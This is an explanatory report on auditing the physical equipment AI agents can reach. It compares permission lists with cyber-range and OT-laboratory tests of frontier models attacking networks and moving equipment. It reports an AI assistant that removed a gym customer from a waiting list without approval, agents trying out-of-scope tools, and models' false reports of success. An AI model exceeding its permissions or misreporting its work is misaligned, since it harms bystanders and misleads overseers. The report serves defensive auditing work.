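# Auditing which physical actuators AI agents can reach through software

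## What an actuator is and how an AI agent can reach one

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical change. Valves, motors, heaters, locks and circuit breakers are all actuators. Software has operated them for decades in factories, power stations and office buildings, and more recently in homes. An AI agent is an AI model that completes tasks over several steps using tools, which are functions it can call to read from or change something outside the model. Some of those tools lead to an actuator. An audit of an agent's physical reach tries to find out which tools do, and what the agent could physically change by using them.

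Listing actuators is easier than tracing how an agent could reach them, because the two rarely connect directly. Between them are usually several programs, often another company's servers, and a controller running its own instructions. Any of these can pass a command on, alter it or block it.

### Sensors, controllers and safety systems

Engineers call the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes operational technology, or OT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of OT, the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, the set point, and sends a command to the actuator. The actuator changes the process, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

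People mostly adjust set points from an operator's screen and leave the control loop to a controller. In a plant, this is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands actuators. Large systems add a central server that collects readings from many PLCs and sends them new set points. An agent connected to a plant would probably adjust set points too, since that takes one command per change, while running the loop would take thousands. The PLC's program would receive the agent's command and then control the valve. Buildings work in much the same way. A badge reader sends a credential to a door controller, which checks it before unlocking the door.

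Hazardous processes also have a safety system, separate from normal control, that brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators. According to the NIST guide, designers traditionally kept safety systems physically apart from the control network, but some modern products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. An auditor therefore has to check whether the two are separate at each site.

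### Four routes from software to the physical world

The shortest route to an actuator is an ordinary API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. *Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (2026) describes an agent that operates optical laboratory instruments this way. The agent uses MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard since November 2024. Each tool performs one defined operation, and the model writes no control code. The server can check inputs and restrict which callers may use which tools.

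*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies agents with far more freedom. These coding agents view a scene through a camera, write a program that calls a robot arm's movement functions, and run it. They need no task demonstrations or retraining. An auditor could read the optical agent's possible actions off its list of tools. The robot-arm agent's list would show a shell, a file system and web access, from which the auditor could learn very little about what the arm might do.

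An agent can also reach an actuator by a longer route, through an industrial control system (ICS), which comprises the controllers, operator screens and networks of a plant or utility. Few agents seem to command equipment this way so far. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes industrial agents that check stock, assign technicians and recommend repairs while conventional controllers keep running the machines. The article relies on vendor examples and one qualitative study, so it is weak evidence about how many plants let agents control equipment. An agent's recommendation can still lead to physical work if a technician follows it.

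Cloud-connected devices receive commands from a server on the internet, often the manufacturer's. The NIST guide describes an industrial version in which a business application sends a control command, a platform (sometimes in the cloud) forwards it, and equipment on site carries it out. An organisation that examines only its own network may miss part of a command's path.

The remaining route is through a person. An agent that can make phone calls or place orders can pay someone to move a box or turn a key, though a person, unlike a relay, can refuse or ask what the job is for. A person is not an actuator in the engineering sense, but the NIST guide counts some systems as OT in which a human supplies the action, such as an alarm that brings a guard when a door is forced. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists monitors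 "and the people looking at them" among an AI system's physical interfaces.

### One command, from the agent to the heater

A home thermostat is a simple example that has all the parts of a longer chain between an agent and an actuator. Google publishes the interface for its Nest models. Suppose someone asks an agent to warm the living room to 22 °C.

When an agent calls a thermostat tool with a number, an auditor could record which agent made the call, the tool, the exact values sent, the time, and whether a person approved it. The exact values matter because they can differ from what the user asked for. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked to "raise the temperature to 72" and sends 72 to a device that uses Celsius. Models can also err in the safer direction. When Yang tested five models on a smart lamp, requests such as setting the brightness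 to 200 mostly produced a call for 100, the top of the scale. Yang proposes that every device declare the unit, permitted range and required permission for each command. An auditor could copy those fields into an inventory.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four labels that tools on MCP servers can already carry. They show whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open set of outside parties. If a tool has no labels, the most cautious value is assumed for all four. The protocol calls the labels hints and warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. No label covers physical effects, so a thermostat tool and a calendar tool could have identical labels.

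Next, the tool's server sends a request to Google's cloud service. According to Google's *Smart Device Management API* reference, each request needs an access token, a digital key that the service issues during authorisation. The auditor could record who authorised the connection, which devices it covers and how to revoke it. The record should also include the service's own restrictions. Google's *Thermostat* documentation states that the heating command accepts only Celsius and works only when the thermostat is in heating mode. The service rejects the command in the energy-saving Eco mode, but an agent with access to the command for leaving Eco mode could remove that obstacle itself. No command can change the temperatures that the user has chosen for Eco mode.

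The thermostat then compares the room's temperature with the new set point and switches the heater on. Google's service reports this as a time-stamped event with the status "HEATING", and it reports "OFFLINE" if the device loses its connection. The heating event can arrive later than the set point event because the thermostat sometimes delays starting to protect the equipment. An auditor who logged only the command would have evidence of a request, but would need the heating event, and ideally a series of temperature readings, to show that anything warmed up. The events in Google's examples list the device, the user and the setting that changed, but not the command that caused the change, so they don't show whether an agent changed the setting or someone turned the dial by hand.

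The agent has no command for the last part in the chain. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *thermal cut-out* (1998) entry, defines such a part as a temperature-sensing control that switches off automatically in abnormal conditions and that the user cannot adjust. In a gas furnace, this part is a limit switch. Trane's *Furnace Limit Switch* page explains that the switch monitors the air temperature inside the furnace's supply duct and shuts off the heat if it rises too far. The auditor could note the switch's model, trip temperature and last test date, and should also note what it does not cover. A limit switch protects against overheating, but not against an agent turning the heating off in winter.

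### Three meanings of "reach"

Whether the agent in this example can reach the heater depends on which of three questions the auditor is asking.

Permitted access is what the agent has permission to command. Its tools, credentials and settings determine this access. For the thermostat, these include the tool and the token.

An agent may be able to reach more actuators than it is permitted to control directly, whether or not anyone intended it. Computer scientists have long made this distinction. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes a program's permissions, which cover what it may do directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob may not open a certain file, but Alice may, and she sends him copies. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission. Similarly, an agent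 with no thermostat tool can affect the heating if it can edit the family calendar and another program reads the calendar and turns up the heating before guests arrive.

In Miller and Shapiro's model, software can affect the outside world only by sending a message to an output device. If no chain of permissions leads from a program to such a device, the program cannot reach it. If a chain does exist, the program might be able to reach the device, and an auditor needs to know how the programs along the chain behave to say more. The analysis assumes that programs work correctly and leaves out hidden channels. Real systems have faults, so a test may find access that the map of permissions ruled out.

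Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI between contextual capabilities, which are what a system can do now with the resources it has, and reachable capabilities, which also include what it could do with resources it can obtain for itself. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator. They recommend auditing any proposal to expand what a system can use, including new actuators and interfaces. An agent's demonstrated access is what a tester has seen it reach. This is a minimum, since the agent may reach more with a better model or in a longer test.

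Last, the auditor has to ask what physical change a command would cause. Setting the heating to 22 °C has no effect in a room that is already at 23 °C, but may run the furnace for hours in a cold house. Predicting the result requires knowledge of the equipment, its controllers, its safety limits and the current conditions, and very little of this appears in the agent's configuration.

### How NIST sorts agents' tools

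An inventory also needs categories. In January 2025, NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify the tools that agents use. That August, NIST published the resulting report, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which contains two taxonomies.

The functional taxonomy divides tools by purpose. Perception tools gather information from sources such as databases, internet search and the physical world. Reasoning tools help with planning, analysis and managing resources such as memory. Action tools directly affect the environment and come in seven types: authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, human interaction and interaction with other agents. The examples of physical extensions are a robotic arm, laboratory tools in a factory setting and a robot in an open environment. The only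 example of human interaction is phone calls.

An auditor who looked only at those two types would miss many of the ways an agent can reach an actuator, because the types describe the tool, and the physical effect may come several steps after the agent uses it. The coding agents that Sun and Zhang tested moved a robot arm by running code. An agent with a web browser could change a thermostat through the thermostat's website. General-purpose tools like these, which have no fixed set of uses, are the hardest entries to describe in an inventory.

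The other taxonomy sorts tools by what they may change and by whether the agent works among trusted material. NIST fills the grid with typical systems:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieving documents to inform an answer | Using one application's screen or API | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Control of a whole computer |

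An agent with only the thermostat tool would fit under constrained write in a trusted environment. If the agent also reads email from strangers, it belongs in the lower row, even though the thermostat tool is the same. The classification therefore has to cover the agent with all its tools.

Neither taxonomy ranks tools by how much harm they could do. Workshop participants separately asked how severe the possible harms are, whether effects accumulate, and whether anyone can reverse them. They also suggested classifying tools by reliability, by the form of the commands, by how easily people can monitor the effects, and by how much the agent may do without a user stepping in. Some favoured combining several of these schemes, as a later framework does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives physical agents such as surgical robots a score of 3 for autonomy, authority to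 act, extent of possible damage and reversibility. It places them in its high-risk tier even though their average across all its dimensions is only 1.92. The average alone can mislead because it doesn't show whether an action can be reversed, which matters when comparing heating a room with making a surgical cut.

### Four starting points for an audit

Published approaches to auditing start in four places. An organisation can list the tools its agents have permission to use and the devices each tool connects to. It can have testers place an agent in an isolated copy of a network and observe what the agent reaches. It can start with a physical harm it wants to prevent, such as an overheated tank, and work back to the software that could cause it. Researchers can also measure whole markets of tools and devices, as *How are AI agents used?* (2026) does with 177,000 published tools.

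## The view that an audit should list what agents are permitted to use

An auditor can begin a permissions audit at a desk by reading the agent's configuration, listing every tool and what it connects to, and asking whether the agent needs each tool.

### Reasons to start with permissions

Agents often have far more access than they need. According to *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a method for trimming agents' permissions, mainstream agent software authorises agents once per session for every tool on the connected servers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent can typically use all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. An agent that drafts maintenance reports may therefore be able to change set points just because both tools are on the same server. An auditor would see this in a permission list before anything went wrong.

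Reading a configuration also does not affect live equipment, whereas a careless test in a working plant could open a real valve. The organisation can act quickly on what it finds, since an administrator may need only a few minutes to withdraw a permission, while fitting a new safety system takes far longer. Configurations are usually files, so a program can compare this month's with last month's and show what has changed.

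This view rests on least privilege, an idea from the 1970s that a program should have only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step calls for a tool, the values the agent sends, how much data comes back, and what authority the agent gives a sub-agent. The values matter a great deal for physical equipment. Permission to set an office to between 19 and 23 °C is much safer than permission to set any temperature, but a list could show both as "thermostat: write".

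### Guidance from government agencies

The best-known supporters of permission lists are government cyber security agencies, although they also recommend testing. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Its main co-author was the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK also co-wrote it.

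The guidance has four voluntary principles. The first is that operators should understand AI, including the risk that staff who rely on it forget how to run equipment by hand. The second is that they should consider whether a plant needs AI or whether an established technology would do the job. The third is governance and assurance, which means assigning responsibility for the AI, auditing it regularly and testing it away from production equipment. The fourth is oversight and failsafe mechanisms, so that the plant can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

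Several of these principles include advice on permissions. CISA and its partners tell operators to inventory AI components and anything that relies on them, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Operators should prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI has no standing connection into it, and should limit active control by AI unless a human is involved. A plant that followed all this advice would have a short permission list. The agencies expect large language models to work mostly in business networks, perhaps on exported plant data, and write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

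The agencies also warn that some equipment now arrives with AI built in, so an operator could have an AI system on site that nobody there chose to install. They advise asking suppliers where the models run and writing into contracts the conditions for switching AI features off.

On 1 May 2026, CISA, ASD's ACSC and four other agencies released a second set of guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers agents in general and is more specific about lists. The agencies say an organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent missing from it. Agents should use only approved tools, in approved versions, and should not be able to change their own privileges. The agencies also suggest separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", where "Actuator" means an agent that carries out actions,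 not a physical device.

The same agencies describe one scenario in which a permission list fails. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only on the day the agent starts work. An attacker who later takes over a minor tool gains all that access. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most control of hazardous machinery even if the list permitted it.

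### A bill of materials for agents

Neither set of guidance includes a form to fill in, but *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) does. It starts from the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a buyer check, for instance, for a library with a known flaw. Such a list can show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval.

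AgentRiskBOM adds ten groups of fields, which cover the agent's owner and purpose, model, prompts, tools, memory and data, the software that runs it, its autonomy, its dealings with other agents, its logs, and the origin of the record itself. For each tool, the record gives the source, protocol, description, permissions, side effects and a risk tier. An organisation can mark a field as unknown, which is more useful to an auditor than a blank. No group specifically covers physical equipment, so an auditor of actuators would need to add the device, its operating range and any safety system that limits it.

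A program then calculates a risk score out of 100 from six inputs: the agent's autonomy, its highest tool tier, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, how long its memory lasts, and how weak its governance is. Governance counts as weaker if, for example, high-risk tools need no approval or the agent has no emergency stop. Dutta and Moharir treat tiers T4 and T5 as high risk but do not explain what separates one tier from the next. Two auditors could therefore put the same valve-control tool in different tiers.

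Fixed rules connect each risk to safeguards. If an agent has high autonomy and a T4 or T5 tool, the rules call for least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs. If an agent communicates with outsiders, the rules call for approval before it sends anything and a list of permitted domains.

Dutta and Moharir completed the form for 13 open-source agents, including the coding agents Aider and OpenHands, the document-search agent PrivateGPT and the multi-agent system MetaGPT. Seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with high-tier tools. The average risk score was 53.5. When they recalculated the scores with a different formula, the ranking stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", in only 46% of cases. The score may help an auditor decide which agent to examine first, but there would be little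 basis for a threshold such as "no agent above 60".

The auditability scores were much lower, averaging 34.6 out of 100 for coding agents and 21.0 for document-search agents. These scores measure whether someone could reconstruct an incident, based on what the agent logs, how long the logs last, whether anyone could alter them, and whether the record tracks changes to prompts and tools. They describe the projects as documented, not every installation, because a company can add its own logging when it installs an agent. An organisation that adds none may be unable to find out later who or what changed a set point.

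Dutta and Moharir also tested whether the form could be used to catch changes. They made 33 alterations to the records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program identified all 33. This was an easy test, because every alteration was to a field that the program compares. The result shows that software can reliably spot a declared change, but the test did not measure how often people declare changes.

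### Roles for people and roles for agents

Industrial software has long controlled access through roles. An administrator gives permissions to a role, such as operator or maintenance engineer, and then assigns people to it. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) adds this method to a platform for industrial agents, with three roles. Admins manage the system, users build and run agents, and clients mostly view results. When someone sends a request to an agent, the software checks whether the person's role covers it and logs the decision.

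Ganie simulated 200 sessions, 50 of which contained an unauthorised request. With no access control, the platform blocked none of the 50. Roles alone blocked 44, and roles with a two-step login blocked 49. The full system increased the average response time from 32 to 55 milliseconds, which would hardly matter for an occasional change of set point. Ganie does not explain why six requests got past the role check. The agents in the test retrieved documents, predicted failures and answered questions, but did not operate any machinery.

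The larger problem for an auditor is that Ganie assigns roles to the people who use the agents. The auditor could learn from these roles who may give an agent instructions, but not which devices the agent can command.

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, give the agents roles too. The system they built at Microsoft governs more than 20 agents that help run network equipment in hundreds of data centres. Each request carries the identities of both the agent and the person who delegated the task, and succeeds only if both have permission. The system checks five things in turn: access to the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values sent, and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is under way. The team responsible for each tool writes its rules in a short text file, which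 an auditor could read directly, and another person must approve any change.

Agents in this system cannot directly change the core platform or network devices. To make such a change, an agent requests a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed in advance. Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. These are a company's figures for its own system, and they could not include unauthorised changes that the system missed. Even so, eight months of real operation is stronger evidence than a simulation.

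The playbooks also show how an accurate list can mislead. The system ran 1,474 of them during the measurement period. An auditor who saw "read only" beside an agent's name might conclude that it changed nothing, even though it could trigger changes by requesting a playbook. This is Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. To capture an agent's authority, the auditor would also need to list the playbooks it can request and what each one does.

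### Limits that the agent cannot change

The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, has motors, shutters and detectors that a wrong command could damage. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience there to recommend how such facilities should connect agents to instruments. They advise treating an agent as a fallible operator and never relying on it to enforce a safety limit, because a model can misread an instruction in its prompt.

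Under this view, a permission list should name the tools, procedures, devices and individual control values that each agent needs, and separate read and write permissions where practical. A scientist might let an agent read every motor position but move only one motor. The list should favour whole procedures over single movements. For example, an agent that needs an image should have a tool for acquiring one, so that tested code moves the motors and operates the shutter in the right order.

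Du and colleagues want limits set as close to the hardware as possible, in firmware or in the control system. These include how far and how fast a motor may move, how long an exposure may last, and which combinations of settings the system must refuse. They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system that is read-only by default and makes individual values writable when a task requires it. The gateway applies to every program on the agent's computer, so changing the agent's code or running a script that makes its own connection doesn't lift the restriction. An auditor could then read the gateway's settings instead of having to understand all the software behind it.

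One tool server at the facility shows what such an entry should contain. An agent can read a device at any time, but the control system refuses a write while an experiment is running, because it can carry out only one such operation at a time. Du and colleagues point out two limits to this protection. It covers only commands that pass through the same queue, so it cannot detect an operator moving a motor by hand or another program with its own connection. The tool server also carries out a write as soon as it receives one, so if a human should approve the command first, the software that runs the agent has to request that approval. Two agents could therefore have identical tools and permissions while only one needs approval to move a motor, and an auditor would have to record the approval requirement separately.

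The paper offers recommendations based on practice and does not measure how often the limits stop a bad command. Its advice also depends on the organisation owning the control system, which is rarely the case with a cloud-connected thermostat.

### A permission list for an office building

An ordinary office shows how far a list can go. Suppose that a company gives an agent the job of booking meeting rooms and getting them ready. The agent has a calendar, an API for the building-management system, a payment card for refreshments and supplies, and a web browser for anything else. CISA and its partners count building-management systems as OT, so even this modest agent has a connection to it. The list might look like this:

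| Tool | Permission | What the auditor can record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Create bookings for 12 rooms | Rooms, actions, account owner | Which other systems read the bookings |
| Building-management API | Read all temperatures; set the 12 rooms to 19–23 °C | Functions, devices, range | Whether the controller enforces the same range |
| Payment card | Spend £200 a month | Limit, approved sellers, expiry date | What each purchase leads to |
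| Browser | Open web pages | Permitted sites, signed-in accounts | Most of what the agent could do on them |

The building-management line is the easiest to complete, even though it is the only one with an obvious physical effect. The API has a fixed set of functions, each of which specifies a device and a value. The auditor can exclude door locks by omitting the function that opens them. A building engineer can then confirm whether the heating controller would reject a setting of 40 °C if the API allowed it.

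The calendar line takes more work. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, observe that an agent today usually gets access to a whole calendar or none of it, so an agent that only needs to add a meeting can also delete one. Their system lets a user grant a single action on a single part of the calendar, such as creating events on 15 October. With permissions that precise, the auditor can fill in the line in a few minutes. But the physical effect of a booking depends on the rest of the building. As in the family-calendar example, a booking might turn on the heating, and the temperature range on the API line may not apply when the heating is triggered this way.

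The auditor can get the card's spending limit and approved sellers from whoever issued it. The limit caps the cost of the purchases but not their effects, since £200 could buy biscuits or several fan heaters, or pay someone to do a job in the building.

The browser's entry is short because "open web pages" covers so much. What the agent can do there depends on the sites it visits and the accounts it is signed in to, and both can change without anyone editing the agent's configuration. If the building-management system has a web page for staff and the browser is signed in to it, the agent may be able to change settings that the API line excludes. On a shopping site, the agent can use the card through the browser. To complete the entry, the auditor would have to list every function of every permitted site.

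Sharma and Grossman do extend their permissions to browsers, but someone first has to identify which parts of each page correspond to which resource. They tried the system on a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. Identifying the parts of each page is feasible for a few sites, but not for the whole web. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* also finds that agents that operate browsers, computers or phones are often unsuited to fine-grained permissions. The company could make the line manageable by allowing only a handful of sites and giving the browser no saved accounts, but the browser would then be less useful. More lists will contain a line like this one as more agents come with general-purpose tools.

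A list of the websites an agent may use can leave out what the agent can do on them. In August 2026, ASD (2026) commented on a news report of an Australian case in which an AI assistant, while booking gym classes for its user, reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal, and the user had approved neither action. An entry such as "may use the gym's booking site" would have been correct but would not have shown that the assistant could do either.

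### Tools that nobody declared

The strongest objection to permission lists is that they contain only what someone has declared. An employee may connect a tool without telling anyone, or a supplier may add AI to a device in an update. A declared tool may also do something its description leaves out.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often tools differ from their descriptions. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers and used a language model to compare each description with the code. The model checked each tool twice, once for agreement and once for disagreement, and a third step settled any conflict. About 11% of the tools had no description. Of the 17,030 that could be compared, this method flagged 1,907 as inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool.

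In a sample of 400 tools that people had also checked, the program found 192 of 197 real mismatches and raised eight false alarms among the 203 accurate descriptions. At the same false alarm rate, about 600 of the 1,907 mismatches it flagged in the full set would be mistakes, and the share of compared tools with a mismatch would be nearer 8% than 11%. Even 8% is far too high for an auditor to copy descriptions into an inventory unchecked.

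Some mismatches matter more than others for an audit of physical effects. The most common kind, at 35% of flagged cases, was a tool that did less than its description said. Usually this would make an inventory longer than necessary, but it is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval, but its code placed the order immediately. A valve-control tool with the same fault would be listed as needing human approval. About a quarter of flagged tools had undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Shi and colleagues did not look for physical effects, so the rate for tools that control equipment is unknown.

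Dutta and Moharir accept that incomplete declarations can hide risks, but argue that a written declaration at least gives reviewers something to check. Shi and colleagues propose that developers update a tool's description whenever they change its code, and that the registries that publish tools compare the description with the code before accepting a tool. This would help with tools whose code is available, but an auditor usually cannot inspect the code on a manufacturer's cloud server.

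A better reply is to make the list enforceable. If the system refuses everything that is not on the list, a forgotten tool won't work, and someone will notice and ask for it. Malik and colleagues found that their agents regularly tried to use tools outside their declared scope, often because the model had invented an ability. They concluded that refusal by default was essential. The gateway that Du and colleagues recommend also guards against tools with misleading descriptions, because it blocks a forbidden write whatever the tool's code does.

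Strict refusal can prevent an agent from finishing its work by denying it a tool it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge these systems by wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop, and finds no agreed standard for doing so. It is also hard to decide what to list for a new agent, because it has no record of past use. *PRISM* suggests withholding tools and observing whether the agent can still complete its task.

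Enforcement works best where the organisation controls the last step before the equipment, as a laboratory does with its own instruments. It is much less effective for the office agent's browser. The system allows the browser because it is on the list, but that permission does not specify what the agent will do on the pages it opens.

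## The view that an audit should test what agents can get to

The entry for the office agent's browser is hard to complete from the configuration alone. An auditor could instead give the agent the browser in a copy of the office's systems, ask it to set a meeting room to 26 °C, and watch what it does. The agent might reply that its heating tool stops at 23 °C, or it might change the temperature through the staff web page. Either way, the auditor would learn something that isn't in the permission list.

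### Reasons to test

A permission list records what an organisation intends an agent to do. The agent's actual reach also depends on unnoticed mistakes in the settings and on how good the model is at finding them.

In one experiment, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had several models look for weaknesses in a computing system with many users. One model found that an ordinary user could get into other users' work and data by combining five steps. The institute's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost under £150 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies price the use of their models, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. Staff time would add to that, but the cost is low enough that an organisation could afford to repeat such a test.

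Testing can also cover agents that the organisation does not run, such as an attacker's, which a permission list would not include. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder at a water utility who used commercial AI tools to help identify the utility's OT. Most published tests on industrial networks simulate this kind of intruder by instructing the model to attack, so they measure what an agent could reach if someone directed it there. They don't show how often an agent would stray while doing ordinary work, which tests of home assistants and robots come closer to measuring.

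### How a cyber range works

Testers usually run these experiments in a cyber range, an isolated network that simulates a real one. They give the agent a starting point in the network and an objective, such as finding a protected file. The agent then works without help, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next.

Simpler tests give a model one puzzle at a time. In AISI's hardest set, each puzzle requires the model to find and exploit a single weakness in a system. No model could complete any of these expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A range is harder because the agent has to complete many steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of its corporate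 range, "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some of this gap arises because small chances of failure compound over many steps. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). This is a rough guide, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that an agent that is good at each part of a task can do all of it.

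Testers need to decide in advance what counts as a completed step. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, describes dividing a challenge into checkpoints and scoring how many the agent passes. Automatic graders can also read the record of each attempt and summarise where the agent got stuck, which saves a lot of work when there are hundreds or thousands of attempts. Partial scores show progress before any model finishes. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

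A checkpoint also needs evidence that does not come from the agent, since a model's report of success can be false. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on an office network for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) and scored them from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors. For an audit of actuators, the last checkpoint should be a physical reading. Opening an operator's screen and closing a valve are separate steps, and the tester can confirm the second from the valve's position.

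### Attempts, budgets and the software around the model

The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because a model's choices vary from run to run. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, a tester who tries it three times has about a one in three chance of seeing only failures. Ten attempts make that much less likely but still give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a long-run rate from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence.

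Repeated attempts also show whether a model can do something reliably or only sometimes. In Booz Allen's test, four models gained administrator control of the network on at least some attempts, but only Claude Mythos did so on every attempt when it started with an employee's login. An auditor who wants to know whether access is possible should count all four. Reliability matters more for estimating how soon someone might use that access.

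Testers should report the token budget because an agent with more tokens can try more things. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A failure therefore means that the agent did not succeed within 100 million tokens, and an attacker could use more. AISI uses a much smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time on shorter tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that results under this cap understate what the models can do, but that without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to measure the difference between them.

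The software that connects a model to its tools and memory can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen gave each model a plain computer without such software to make the comparison fair. When its testers added the software to Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, it rivalled Claude Mythos. A model's published score may therefore be too low for an agent built on it, so an organisation should test its whole agent as it runs at work.

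Refusals are another reason to test the whole agent. Booz Allen gave the same task to two OpenAI models. The general model refused, and the one adapted for cyber security carried it out. If a model refuses a request during an audit, the agent may still be able to reach the equipment, because the refusal is evidence only of how the model behaves with that wording and those settings.

### Cooling Tower

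AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial site. Like many real sites, the simulated one has office computing (IT) as well as OT, and an agent has to get through IT sections to finish.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck on the IT sections. AISI added that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT). A range with steps in a fixed order tests the later steps only if the agent passes the earlier ones, so the April attempts produced little evidence either way about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

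In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of the same model. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so an auditor who recorded only the name would have two contradictory results for one model. AISI notes that its estimates can change as much with a later version of a model as with a new release. The record of a test should therefore include the exact version.

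The April failure would do little to reassure an organisation that connects its own agents to equipment. The model failed on the office side of the simulated site, and an agent with a legitimate building-management tool, or a browser signed in to the heating page, is already past that point. To learn what such an agent could do, a tester would need to start some attempts from the access it already has, as well as from outside. Starting from several points would also let the tester examine later steps even when an agent can't get past a difficult early one.

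Even the May result comes from a setting that favoured the attacker. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended networks in which the agent starts with a foothold, and it told the models to attack. The three successes show that a model could complete an industrial range without human help, which nobody had shown a month earlier.

### Tests in industrial laboratories

Booz Allen later tested AI agents on industrial equipment in its isolated OT laboratory. Townsend reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (October 2026) that the models met every objective across eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, tried other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

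The 16 minutes began after the edge of the network was breached, so they do not include the time an outsider would need to get in. They matter most to defenders who rely on people to respond. If a plant's security staff take half an hour to read an alert and telephone the control room, an agent this fast would reach the control network before they acted. Separation that works without anyone noticing an attack, such as the read-only gateway that Du and colleagues recommend, does not depend on how quickly staff respond.

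The perfect score is harder to compare with AISI's 3 in 10. "Every objective met" could describe agents that succeeded on each attempt or agents that succeeded once after many failures. The models were probably newer by October, and the two organisations built different networks and set different objectives. The laboratory result is good evidence that current models can operate industrial equipment they have not seen before, but it is not evidence that they would succeed every time at a working plant.

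Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 OT security assessments and three OT laboratories. ExecutiveBiz reported that when the firm published its earlier test on office networks, it also introduced a product that leads attackers' AI towards decoys and called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they were ready for AI attacks. A firm that sells protection gains from alarming findings and can choose which scenarios to build, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. However, AISI sells nothing to plant operators, and its results had been moving in the same direction since the spring.

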